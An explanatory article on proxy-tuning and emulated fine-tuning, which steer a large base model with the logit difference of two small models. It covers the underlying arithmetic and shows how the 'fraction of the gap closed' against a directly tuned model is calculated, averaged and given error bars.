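# The directly fine-tuned large model as the reference for proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning

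## How two small models steer a large one, and what the result is compared with

Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning make a large language model behave as if it had been fine-tuned, without changing its weights. Both run a small fine-tuned model and the same small model before fine-tuning alongside the large one, and use the difference between the small models' outputs to correct the large model's output at every step. Researchers usually compare the result with a directly fine-tuned large model, and report how much of the gap between the original large model and the fine-tuned one the correction closes. The best-known figure is 88%, for Meta's Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights.

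A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The next token is either the most probable one or a random draw from these probabilities, and the process repeats with that token appended to the text.

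Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. This produces a base model, which holds a lot of information but tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers written by people, or on human judgments of which answer is better. Meta used both kinds of data to turn its Llama-2 base models into the Llama-2-Chat models.

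Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices in each layer, whose products are added to the frozen weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 64, this means training about half a million numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Either method produces a directly tuned large model, but both need access to the large model's weights.

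### The rule, on one choice of word

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, avoid touching those weights. They take a small pretrained model and fine-tune it. The tuned version is the small expert, and the untuned version is the small anti-expert. At every token, all three models read the same text so far, and the next-token probabilities are

softmax(large base + small expert − small anti-expert),

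where each name stands for that model's logits. The small models may come from a different family than the large one, but all three need the same vocabulary, because the rule adds and subtracts scores token by token.

Suppose the text so far is "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three continuations are possible: "Which" (the start of another quiz question), "Canberra" and "Sydney". The logits below are invented.

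| Next word | Large base | Small expert | Small anti-expert | Expert − anti-expert | Steered logit | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | 3.9% |
| Canberra | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 3.0 | 78.6% |
| Sydney | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 1.5 | 17.5% |

The large base model gives "Which" a probability of 69%, so it would most likely continue the quiz. The small expert answers the question but gives the wrong city, Sydney, a probability of 59%. Fine-tuning lowered the small model's score for "Which" by three points and raised its scores for both cities by one. Applying the same change to the large model removes its tendency to ask another question and keeps Canberra more likely than Sydney.

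The example works because fine-tuning changed the logits for both cities by the same amount. If it had raised Sydney's logit by three points in the small model, the steered logit for Sydney would be 3.5 and the wrong answer would score highest. The correction transfers whatever the small model learned in tuning, including its mistakes.

In terms of probabilities, the rule is a multiplication:

steered probability ∝ large base × small expert ÷ small anti-expert.

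The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to sum to one. In the example, the small expert gives "Which" a probability of 4.9% and the anti-expert gives it 73.6%, so the large model's probability for that word shrinks by a factor of about 15. The probabilities of both cities grow by a factor of 3.6. Rescaling then gives the percentages in the table. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced this formula in *DExperts*, where they steered a model away from toxic text with an expert tuned on harmless comments and an anti-expert tuned on toxic ones.

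The sum can also be regrouped as

small expert + (large base − small anti-expert).

The bracket now holds the large pretrained model's logits minus the small one's, a difference of 0 for "Which", +1 for Canberra and −1 for Sydney. Adding this difference to the small expert's logits gives the same totals. The method can therefore be read as starting from a small model that already behaves well and adding what pretraining at a larger scale contributed.

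Liu and colleagues use the regrouped form to interpret one of their weaker results. They steered a 13B model with a 7B expert for Python code and evaluated it on a standard programming test, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts is correct. The steered model solved 65.7% of the problems, while the small expert alone solved 68.9%. They hypothesize that more generic pretraining adds little once a model has specialized in a domain. Measured from the large base model, which scored 33.7%, the same result is a gain of 32 points, so the interpretation depends heavily on the starting point even though the arithmetic is identical.

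The correction usually doesn't change which token is most probable. When Liu and colleagues steered Llama-2-13B with the 7B chat and base models, the most probable token changed at 13.5% of positions on math word problems and at 24.6% on a toxicity test, with the changes concentrated near the start of the response. In the equations of the math answers, the correction raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of the equals sign, where the model has to set up the reasoning, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct. This fits the view that fine-tuning affects how a model approaches and phrases an answer much more than what facts it can supply.

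Multiplying the difference between expert and anti-expert by a factor above or below one makes the steering stronger or weaker. Liu and colleagues used a factor of one in their main experiments, but they also varied it from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of often misleading questions. Truthfulness kept rising with the factor, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. The same pair of small models can therefore produce steered models with different scores.

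### The same rule from a reward and a penalty

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, arrive at this arithmetic from reinforcement learning, in which training pushes a model toward outputs that earn a high reward. They treat fine-tuning as a search for the model that maximizes

average reward − β × (divergence from the base model).

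The divergence, known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a complete response y with reward r(x, y), the best model assigns

base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one.

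The next step is to solve the formula for the reward. Given a base model and its fine-tuned version, the fine-tuned version is optimal for the reward β × log(fine-tuned ÷ base), which Mitchell and colleagues call an implicit reward. This reward exists even if nobody trained the model with reinforcement learning. *From r to Q* (2024) extends the point to single tokens, where any logits a language model produces are optimal for some reward. The premise is therefore very easy to meet. Even a badly tuned model is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the derivation doesn't show that the reward is a good one.

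Putting the implicit reward back into the formula with the same base model simply gives the fine-tuned model again. Emulated fine-tuning (EFT) becomes useful when the reward and the penalty use models of different sizes. The small pair supplies the reward, and the large base model replaces the small one in the penalty. The solution is then proportional to large base × small expert ÷ small anti-expert, as in proxy-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues call this case up-scaling. In their illustration, the user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small expert names a place but not the right city, while the large base model has the right facts but does not reliably answer the question. In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) also describe EFT as replacing the base model inside the penalty, and call proxy-tuning "almost the same approach."

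The two rules differ in one respect before any sampling starts, because the EFT solution is a distribution over complete responses. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities at each token, which turns their formula into the proxy-tuning rule. The exact solution would also weight each candidate token by how well its possible continuations score, and the token-by-token version drops that weight. This changes nothing when all the models are the same size, because the weight is then one for every token. It starts to matter once the large base model differs from the small one, which is the only case of practical interest.

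Each token choice, on its own, is still exactly optimal. *Proxy OPD* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the difference between the two small models as a signal for training a larger one, derives the best distribution at one fixed point in the text. The formula includes a setting λ that controls how cautiously the larger model follows the small pair, and at λ = 1 it is the proxy-tuning rule. The error comes from chaining many such choices. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) makes the same kind of approximation when it blends the logits of a model before and after alignment training.

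It is hard to say how much accuracy is lost by multiplying probabilities token by token instead of over whole responses. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, give an example where the loss is large. They prompted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for a favorite physicist and separately for a favorite author, then multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who are both. Multiplying token by token put too much weight on "a great guy" and too little on "Carl Sagan", because bland openings are likely under both prompts at every step. They then asked GPT-2 directly for a favorite physicist and author. The probabilities from multiplying whole responses correlated with the model's answers at 0.958, compared with 0.090 for multiplying token by token.

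*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) gives contrary evidence. It combines answer probabilities across several chains of reasoning. In that setting, a correction toward the whole-response solution that took more compute mostly changed the wording of answers and had little effect on task performance. Neither experiment divides by an anti-expert, so neither measures the error in up-scaling. But the results make it unsafe to assume that a steered model scores the same as the optimum in the derivation.

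### Why the yardstick is a directly tuned large model

That optimum depends on three models: the large base model, the small expert and the small anti-expert. No released chat model appears in the formula. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, make the underlying assumption easy to see. A tuned model's logits always equal

large base + (large tuned − large base),

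and proxy-tuning replaces the bracket with the corresponding difference between two small models. Whether the two differences resemble each other is a question about how training went at each size. Meta trained the 7B and 70B chat models separately, and the larger one may have learned things in fine-tuning that the smaller one could not. A steered 70B model could match the optimum in the EFT derivation perfectly and still score below Llama-2-70B-Chat. It could also score above it, as Liu and colleagues found on the open-ended version of TruthfulQA.

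A steered model need not correspond closely to any particular chat model. Hayase and colleagues steered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of 1B models from OLMo 2, a family developed by the Allen Institute for AI, after converting all three models to predict bytes so that their different vocabularies did not matter. The steered model scored 76.6% on grade-school math problems, compared with 55.3% for the large base model and 51.9% for the small expert. The closest counterpart would be a Llama model fine-tuned with the OLMo 2 recipe, but the comparison does not include one. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) likewise uses a 1.5B reasoning model to steer Qwen2.5-32B and reports its main result, a relative improvement of 21.5%, over the unsteered 32B model.

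The target also depends on the choice of small models. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies this dependence when the difference between the small models is used to train a larger model instead of steering it during generation. When the expert and the anti-expert agree on more of their likely tokens, subtraction removes more of what the expert learned, and less is left to transfer. Even the small expert's own improvement does not reliably predict the large model's gain. Two successive stretches of reinforcement learning improved the small model by similar amounts, 4.80 and 5.39, but one produced a much larger gain in the large model.

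Comparing a steered model with a directly tuned one is therefore an empirical choice that does not follow from the arithmetic. It is still the natural choice, because both founding papers offer their method as a substitute for direct tuning. Liu and colleagues aim to close the gap between a base model and its directly tuned version. Mitchell and colleagues present up-scaling as a way to capture much of the benefit of fine-tuning a large model when someone can tune only a small one. Anyone deciding between the two routes wants to know how far the substitute falls short of direct tuning. Measuring improvement over the base model does not show this, since direct tuning would have improved on the base model as well.

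The directly tuned large model is thus the reference, and its score counts as 100%. This model can come from different sources, even within one paper. For general instructions and code, Liu and colleagues compared against models that Meta had already tuned and released. For trivia questions and math problems, they fine-tuned the large models themselves, on the same data as the small expert.

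## How the fraction of the gap closed is calculated

Let B be the large base model's score on some test, P the steered (proxy-tuned) model's score and D the directly tuned large model's score. The gap closed is

R = (P − B) ÷ (D − B).

The fraction of the gap closed, R, is the improvement from steering divided by the improvement from direct tuning. With a base score of 20, a steered score of 50 and a tuned score of 60, R is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. R is zero if steering leaves the score unchanged, negative if steering lowers it, and above 100% if the steered model beats the reference. Because 0% corresponds to the large base model's score, the small expert on its own usually scores well above 0% too.

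Other fields use the same ratio. Researchers who train agents to play Atari video games set random play at 0 and an average human player at 1. In drug trials with three groups of patients, the placebo is the floor and an established drug is the reference. *The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses* (Mielke and Munk, 2009) develops tests of whether a new drug keeps at least a chosen fraction of the established drug's effect. Mielke and Munk note that shifting or rescaling all the scores together doesn't change this fraction. The fraction is also the same whether high or low scores are good, since reversing the scale flips the sign of both differences.

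### The five measures behind the 88%

The 88% for Llama-2-70B is an average over five measures from four datasets. Liu and colleagues steered the 70B base model with the 7B chat and base models, and used Meta's 70B chat model as the reference. The measures are:

- AlpacaFarm, with 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 compares each response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won.
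- GSM, with 1,319 arithmetic word problems. The last number in the response counts as the answer.
- ToxiGen, which gives the model a list of hateful statements about one of 14 demographic groups, with 200 prompts per group. A classifier decides whether the continuation is toxic, and lower scores are better.
- TruthfulQA in multiple-choice form, with 817 questions. Each one offers the best answer and up to three wrong ones.
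- TruthfulQA in open-ended form, with the same questions but no options. Two tuned GPT-3 models judge the responses, and the score is the percentage that are both truthful and informative.

All the tests are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contains no worked examples. Liu and colleagues chose this because the chat models often failed to follow the format of such examples. Every model outputs its most probable token at each step.

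The models get different prompts, however. Chat models receive the question inside the markers they saw in training. On TruthfulQA they also receive a paragraph telling them to be helpful, safe and honest, which Liu and colleagues say improves their performance dramatically. In the steered model, only the small expert gets the chat prompt, while the large base model and the anti-expert get the plain question. So on TruthfulQA, the gap between B and D includes the effect of the added instructions as well as that of tuning.

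| Measure | Base (B) | Steered (P) | Directly tuned (D) | P − B | D − B | Gap closed, 70B | Gap closed, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| GSM | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 22.4 | 42.2 | 53.1% | 76.7% |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −67.4 | −67.4 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 16.9 | 26.0 | 65.0% | 81.7% |
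| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 121.4% | 105.1% |

The scores in the table are for 70B, and the last column repeats the calculation for the 13B model with the same 7B expert.

Steering closes nearly all of the gap on AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen, where the base model does very badly, but only a little more than half of it in arithmetic. The steered 70B model solves over three times as many word problems as the base model, but the directly tuned model solves another 20 out of every 100.

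The share of the gap closed on arithmetic (GSM) also falls with model size, from 76.7% at 13B to 53.1% at 70B. It falls because the reference, the directly tuned model, improves much more than the steered model does. The directly tuned model's score rises from 32.4% to 51.8%, while the steered model's rises from 26.4% to 32.0%.

A change in the base model's score can also have a large effect on the result. Liu and colleagues observe that the base models struggle to address the question at all on GSM and AlpacaFarm. Suppose a better prompt raised the 70B base model's GSM score from 9.6% to 20% and left the other two scores unchanged. The gap closed would drop from 53.1% to 37.7%, even though the steered model would be just as good at arithmetic.

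R also depends on the scale used to measure improvement, which here is percentage points. Mielke and Munk allow for other scales, including log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. This scale gives more weight to improvements near 0% or 100%. In log-odds, the 70B model closes 64.3% of the GSM gap instead of 53.1%. Percentage points are easier to interpret and are probably the right default.

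### Turning five shares into one

The five shares at 70B average 87.3%, compared with 88.1% in the paper. At 13B the average is 91.8%, compared with 91.1%. Both differences are small, and all the calculations here use the scores as printed.

There are several other reasonable ways to combine the same numbers:

| Summary | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five shares | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| Mean, counting TruthfulQA once | 91.4% | 85.9% |
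| Mean after capping each share at 100% | 90.8% | 83.1% |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest share | 92.3% | 87.4% |
| Total of P − B divided by total of D − B | 94.7% | 89.6% |
| Lowest single share | 76.7% | 53.1% |

In the plain mean, a surplus on one task offsets a shortfall on another. Open-ended TruthfulQA, at 121.4%, makes the 70B average 4.3 points higher than it would be if that score had only equaled the reference. This offsets almost half of the amount by which GSM lowers the average. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants a model for arithmetic, because being more truthful doesn't make the model better at word problems.

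Capping counts any share above 100% as exactly 100%, so a very high share on one task can't offset a low share on another. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compared several agents on 57 Atari games, using the formula above with a human player as the reference. MuZero had the highest mean, 5,662%, but the lowest capped mean, 89.9%. It reached 27,469% on Beam Rider and did no better than random play on Venture. The paper's own agent had a lower uncapped mean, 4,766%, but beat the human score on every game, so its capped mean was 100%.

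The proxy-tuning results are much less extreme, and capping lowers the 70B average by only 4.3 points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a closely related number, the average shortfall below a target score, for cases where improvements beyond the target are not very important. For the 70B model this shortfall is 16.9%, which is 100% minus the capped mean. It suits a reader who wants to know how much they lose by steering instead of tuning. It doesn't suit a reader who cares about truthfulness itself, because the steered 70B model answered 92.3% of the questions truthfully and the chat model 85.8%. Whether such a surplus is a merit of steering or a flaw in the reference is a separate question.

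Capping also biases the average downward. If a steered model is truly equal to the reference on every task, chance will put some shares a little above 100% and others a little below. Capping lowers the high shares to 100% without raising the low ones, so the average comes out below 100%.

Pooling adds up the improvements across tasks before dividing. At 70B, steering gains 222.2 points in total and direct tuning gains 248.0, which gives 89.6%. This equals a weighted mean of the per-task fractions, with each task weighted in proportion to its gap. AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen together get 62% of the weight and GSM gets 17%, so pooling favors the tasks on which the base model started worst. It also adds points of win rate to points of accuracy and toxicity as if they were equivalent. Its advantage is stability, since a task with a tiny gap can hardly affect the total.

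Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it for 26 Atari games because a few easy games would otherwise inflate the average. With only five shares, the nearest equivalent is to drop the highest and lowest and average the other three. This gives 87.4%, which is almost the same as the plain mean but excludes the arithmetic score.

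I don't think any of these averages is the correct one. They range from 83% to 90% for the same model, and all are far above the result for arithmetic. The table of shares is short enough to print in full and is more useful than any single number calculated from it.

### The error of the ratio

Every score in the table comes from a limited number of questions, and another set of equally good questions would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy s on n questions is

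√(s × (1 − s) ÷ n).

On GSM, this gives 0.8 points for the 70B base model, 1.3 for the steered model and 1.4 for the directly tuned one.

All three errors affect R, but not equally. Raising P by one point raises R by 1 ÷ (D − B). Raising D by one point lowers it by about R ÷ (D − B), and raising B by one point lowers it by about (1 − R) ÷ (D − B). Squaring these effects, multiplying each by the variance of its score (the square of the standard error) and adding them up gives

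Var(R) ≈ [var(P) + R² var(D) + (1 − R)² var(B)] ÷ (D − B)².

The formula assumes that the errors in the three scores are independent. When R is close to 100%, the base model's error hardly matters, and the reference's error counts as much as the steered model's.

For GSM at 70B, the variances in squared percentage points are 1.65 for the steered model, 1.89 for the tuned model and 0.66 for the base model. With R = 0.531, the bracket is

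1.65 + 0.282 × 1.89 + 0.220 × 0.66 ≈ 2.33.

Its square root is 1.53 points. Dividing this by the gap of 42.2 points gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 60%.

Mielke and Munk test whether a treatment keeps at least half of the reference's effect without dividing. They compare the treatment's score with the halfway point between the reference and the placebo. For GSM, the halfway point between 9.6% and 51.8% is 30.7%. The steered model scores 1.3 points above this, with a standard error of 1.5. So the data don't firmly establish that steering closes even half of the arithmetic gap, although the best estimate is close to half.

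The same formula gives standard errors of 1.8 points for AlpacaFarm, 8.1 for multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 8.4 for the open-ended version. For ToxiGen it gives zero, because the steered and tuned scores are both reported as 0.0%. Zero is too low, since a model with a true rate of about 0.1% could also score 0.0% on 2,800 prompts, but this makes almost no difference when the gap is 67.4 points.

If the five shares are treated as independent, the standard error of the mean is about 2.5 points at 70B and about 2.7 at 13B, so the 4.4-point difference between the two sizes could easily be chance. The drop on GSM alone is 23.7 points, with a standard error of about 7, and is much less likely to be chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to the clearest change with size in the data.

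### Why narrow gaps make the ratio unstable

The formula divides by D − B, so an error in steered accuracy changes R more when the gap is smaller. One extra point of steered accuracy raises R by 2.4 points on GSM, where the gap is 42.2 points, and by 3.9 points on open-ended TruthfulQA, where the gap is 25.7.

Liu and colleagues also report the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were informative, whether or not they were true. At 70B, the base model scores 93.6%, the steered model 92.8% and the chat model 93.8%. The fraction of the gap closed is therefore −0.8 ÷ 0.2, or −400%. Despite that figure, the three models are about equally informative. The 0.2-point gap between the base and chat models is about two questions, much smaller than its standard error of 1.2 points.

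Research on weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, has less extreme cases. It uses the same ratio, with the weak model as the floor. In one experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model solves 11.4% of the problems and the reference solves 19.6%. Accuracies between 12.0% and 21.8% correspond to recovered shares between 7% and 127%. Each percentage point of accuracy changes the share by about 12 points.

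Papers that report an error for the ratio may still understate it. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives one accuracy as 0.775 ± 0.009 and the corresponding share of the gap closed as 0.421 ± 0.042. The second error equals the first divided by a gap of about 0.21, which treats the floor and the reference as known exactly. The same calculation for GSM would reduce the standard error from 3.6 points to 3.0.

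If the gap is small enough, no standard error is adequate. Mielke and Munk discuss a depression trial with 84 to 88 patients per group. Remission rates were 29.5% on placebo, 36.9% on the established drug and 50.0% on the new one. The new drug's effect is therefore 278% of the established drug's, and the formula gives a standard error of 242 points. But the denominator, the established drug's advantage over placebo, is 7.4 points with a standard error of 7.2, so its true value could well be zero.

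*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that if the 95% interval for the denominator includes zero, the correct 95% range for the ratio has no finite limits. It may exclude a few values or none. In such cases, any method that always returns finite limits can be badly wrong, including the variance formula and the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates error by redrawing the data many times. The variance formula works well when the denominator is many standard errors from zero. The GSM gap at 70B is about 26 standard errors wide, so the interval calculated above does not have this problem.

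Leaving out every task whose gap is too narrow doesn't fully solve this. Franz points out that if researchers report a ratio only when its confidence limits are finite, the stated confidence level no longer holds for the ratios they report. For tasks with a narrow gap, it is better to report B, P and D without a percentage.

The ratio can also fail because the reference is worse than the floor. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the ratio invalid in that case. The denominator is then negative, so a steered model gets a negative share if it improves on the base model and a positive share if it does worse.

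### Shared questions and paired resampling

The independence assumption suits a drug trial, where each group consists of different patients. So Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Conducting the non-inferiority test for the means with unknown coefficient of variation*, resample the patients in each group separately when they bootstrap this kind of ratio. But the base, steered and tuned language models all answer the same questions. A hard word problem tends to be hard for all of them, so an unusually easy set of problems would raise several scores at once.

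Miller shows that comparing two models question by question reduces the error in the estimated difference between them whenever the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be reliably distinguishable if the analysis doesn't pair the results by question, and by 8 points if it does. If each model also answers every question many times and the analysis averages the results, the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points.

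Correlations between the three models' scores can raise or lower the standard error of the gap closed. When R is between 0 and 100%, a positive correlation between the steered model and either of the other two reduces the error. A positive correlation between the base and tuned models increases it, because their scores then rise and fall together while the steered score does not change. For GSM, if the steered and tuned models' results had a correlation of 0.5 and the base model's results were uncorrelated with both, the standard error would fall from 3.6 points to 2.8. The published table does not include the true correlations, and they cannot be calculated from averages.

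With the individual results, a paired bootstrap takes care of all the correlations at once:

1. Draw 1,319 GSM questions at random from the original 1,319, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, take the results of all three models.
3. Calculate B, P and D on this new set, and then R.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values of R.

Drawing separate questions for each model would again treat their results as independent. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average, where the simple formula is enough, but makes an exception for complicated estimators. A ratio of two differences may reasonably count as one. When the gap is wide, one can instead subtract R times the tuned model's result and (1 − R) times the base model's result from the steered model's result on each question. Dividing the standard error of the average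 of these numbers by D − B gives a value close to the bootstrap's.

The two versions of TruthfulQA use the same 817 questions, so when questions are redrawn to estimate the error of the five-task average, each question's multiple-choice and open-ended results should be drawn together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise redraws whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which ignores the links between questions.

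This is easy to do but requires the result for every question, which is why *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, takes a table of individual items as input. If a paper reports only average scores, readers can use only the independent version of the formula.

Even a paired interval accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Wang lists the random seed, settings and number of steps used in training as further sources of variation. The 70B comparison uses one chat model as the reference and one 7B chat model as the expert. Repeating Meta's training with a different seed could change both P and D, and resampling GSM questions cannot measure by how much.

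## Percentages that measure different things under similar names

The figures of 88% for proxy-tuning, nearly 70% for EFT and 96.4% for a later method are not comparable, because each calculation treats a different score as 0%, though all three seem to measure the share of direct tuning's benefit that steering delivers.

All three have the form

(P − F) ÷ (D − F),

where P and D are the steered and directly tuned models' scores, as before, and F is the floor. Liu and colleagues use the large base model's score, B, as the floor. Mitchell and colleagues use E, the score of the small expert on its own. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, simply divide P by D, which is the same as setting the floor to zero. Their percentage is a score ratio, although they too describe it as closing a gap.

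As long as the steered model scores below the reference, a higher floor gives a lower percentage. On GSM, for example, the steered 70B model scores 32.0% and the chat model, which is the reference, scores 51.8%. These same scores give 61.8% with a floor of zero, 53.1% with the base model's 9.6% as the floor, and 31.3% with the 7B expert's 23.0%.

### One set of scores, three floors

The next table applies the three calculations to the 70B results in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*.

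| Measure | Small expert's score (E) | Score ratio | Gap closed from the base model | Gap closed from the small expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 82.5 | 97.3% | 97.2% | 69.6% |
| GSM | 23.0 | 61.8% | 53.1% | 31.3% |
| ToxiGen | 0.0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | undefined |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 86.7% | 65.0% | 26.6% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 106.9% | 121.4% | −223.5% |
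| Mean | | 90.5% | 87.3% | none |

The score ratio and the gap closed from the base model are almost identical on AlpacaFarm, because the base model wins only 3.7% of comparisons and subtracting its score changes little. They differ by more than 20 points on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, because the base model already answers 42.3% of the questions correctly and the score ratio counts that performance as an effect of steering.

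The score ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. The steered model gets 68.0% of the GSM problems wrong and the chat model 48.2%, so the ratio of their error rates is 141%. The gap closed is 53.1% either way. The ToxiGen score is the percentage of toxic responses, and it is 0.0% for both models, so the ratio of the printed scores is undefined (zero divided by zero). The 100% in the table comes from counting harmless responses.

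Nearly equal score ratios can accompany very different improvements from steering. The steered 70B model has a score ratio of 79.3% on CodexEval, a Python programming test, and 79.4% on GSM when Liu and colleagues used an expert tuned specifically for GSM problems. But steering closed only 32.0% of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned model on CodexEval, compared with 76.0% on GSM. The base model could already solve 62.0% of the CodexEval problems, so most of the steered model's score there was not due to steering.

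With the small expert as the floor, the formula gives no meaningful percentage for two of the five rows. On ToxiGen, the 7B expert and the 70B chat model both score 0.0%, so there is no gap to close. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the 7B expert scores 81.3% and the 70B chat model 79.6%. The steered model beats both with 85.1%, but the formula returns −223.5% because the denominator is negative. The 1.7-point difference between the 7B expert and the 70B chat model is smaller than its standard error of 2.0, so its sign is uncertain.

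The percentages in the remaining rows are less precise when the expert replaces the base model as the floor. On AlpacaFarm, this change shrinks the gap from 86.7 points to 7.9. By the variance formula for the ratio, the standard error grows from 1.8 percentage points to about 18, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 105%. The GSM result is more precise, with an interval from about 21% to 42%.

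### EFT's result of nearly 70%

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know what a model gains when only its pretraining or only its fine-tuning gets larger. They took 256 single-turn prompts from a set of dialogues by the AI company Anthropic, mostly everyday requests such as movie recommendations. Another 256 prompts, each at most 30 words long, came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of science, history and everyday life.

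Four systems answered every prompt. The small expert and the directly tuned large model were ordinary models. The third system, the up-scaled model, used the difference between a small tuned model and a small base model to steer a large base model. The fourth, which Mitchell and colleagues call down-scaling, used the difference between a large tuned model and a large base model to steer a small base model. Down-scaling has little practical use, since anyone who can run it already has the large tuned model, but it isolates the effect of fine-tuning at a larger scale.

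The experiment was repeated in three model families: Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon. The large base models had 65, 70 and 180 billion weights, and the small models had 7 billion in every family. For Llama-1, the largest tuned model had only 33 billion.

GPT-4 scored factuality by counting the factual errors in each response, and helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. Mitchell and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the small expert was at 0 and the large tuned model at 1. Up-scaling produced nearly 70% of the factuality gain, averaged over the three families and both sets of prompts.

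The emulated fine-tuning paper describes the helpfulness results of up-scaling as "some consistent improvements." Down-scaling tended to improve helpfulness more, while up-scaling tended to improve factuality more. This supports the paper's view that a model gets its knowledge mostly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning at a larger scale makes it better at doing what the user wants. The figure of nearly 70% therefore describes factuality, where up-scaling does best, and is not an average over everything that direct tuning improves.

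To check GPT-4's count of errors, Mitchell and colleagues had people look for factual errors in 100 responses to ELI5 questions. The human labels and GPT-4's agreed on whether a response contained any error in only 61% of cases. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements carefully and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. If GPT-4 and the human labelers were always right when they agreed, GPT-4 would have been wrong on about 9% of the responses.

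If the judge made mistakes equally often for every model, the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor and the normalized result would not change. But the result would be biased if the judge overlooked more errors in one model's style of writing, and the check covered responses from only one model, Falcon-40B-instruct.

Small changes in the raw scores can also move the normalized result a lot. The up-scaled Llama-2 model made 0.300 factual errors per prompt. Mitchell and colleagues tried three versions of a filter that limits how strongly the large model can promote unlikely tokens, and the error rates ranged from 0.289 to 0.352. If the small expert made 0.40 errors per prompt and the large tuned model made 0.25 (both figures are invented), a score of 0.300 would recover 67% of the gain, and 0.352 only 32%.

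Mitchell and colleagues have a good reason to use the small expert as the floor. They point out that a pretrained model usually needs careful prompting to perform a task at all, which makes it hard to measure what fine-tuning added. Both ends of their scale are tuned models, which don't need such prompting.

Their floor also shows what someone who already has a small expert would gain by attaching a large base model to it. The addition slows generation. On the Anthropic prompts, the 7B Llama-2 expert alone generated 28.0 tokens per second, compared with 6.0 for the up-scaled model. Speculative decoding, in which the small expert drafts several tokens and the other models check them together, raised the up-scaled model's speed to 13.8.

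The large base model on its own was not one of the four systems, so the gap closed from the base model cannot be calculated for EFT. If it were known how much of that gap the small expert closes alone, the conversion would be easy. Calling this share e,

gap closed from base = e + (1 − e) × gap closed from expert.

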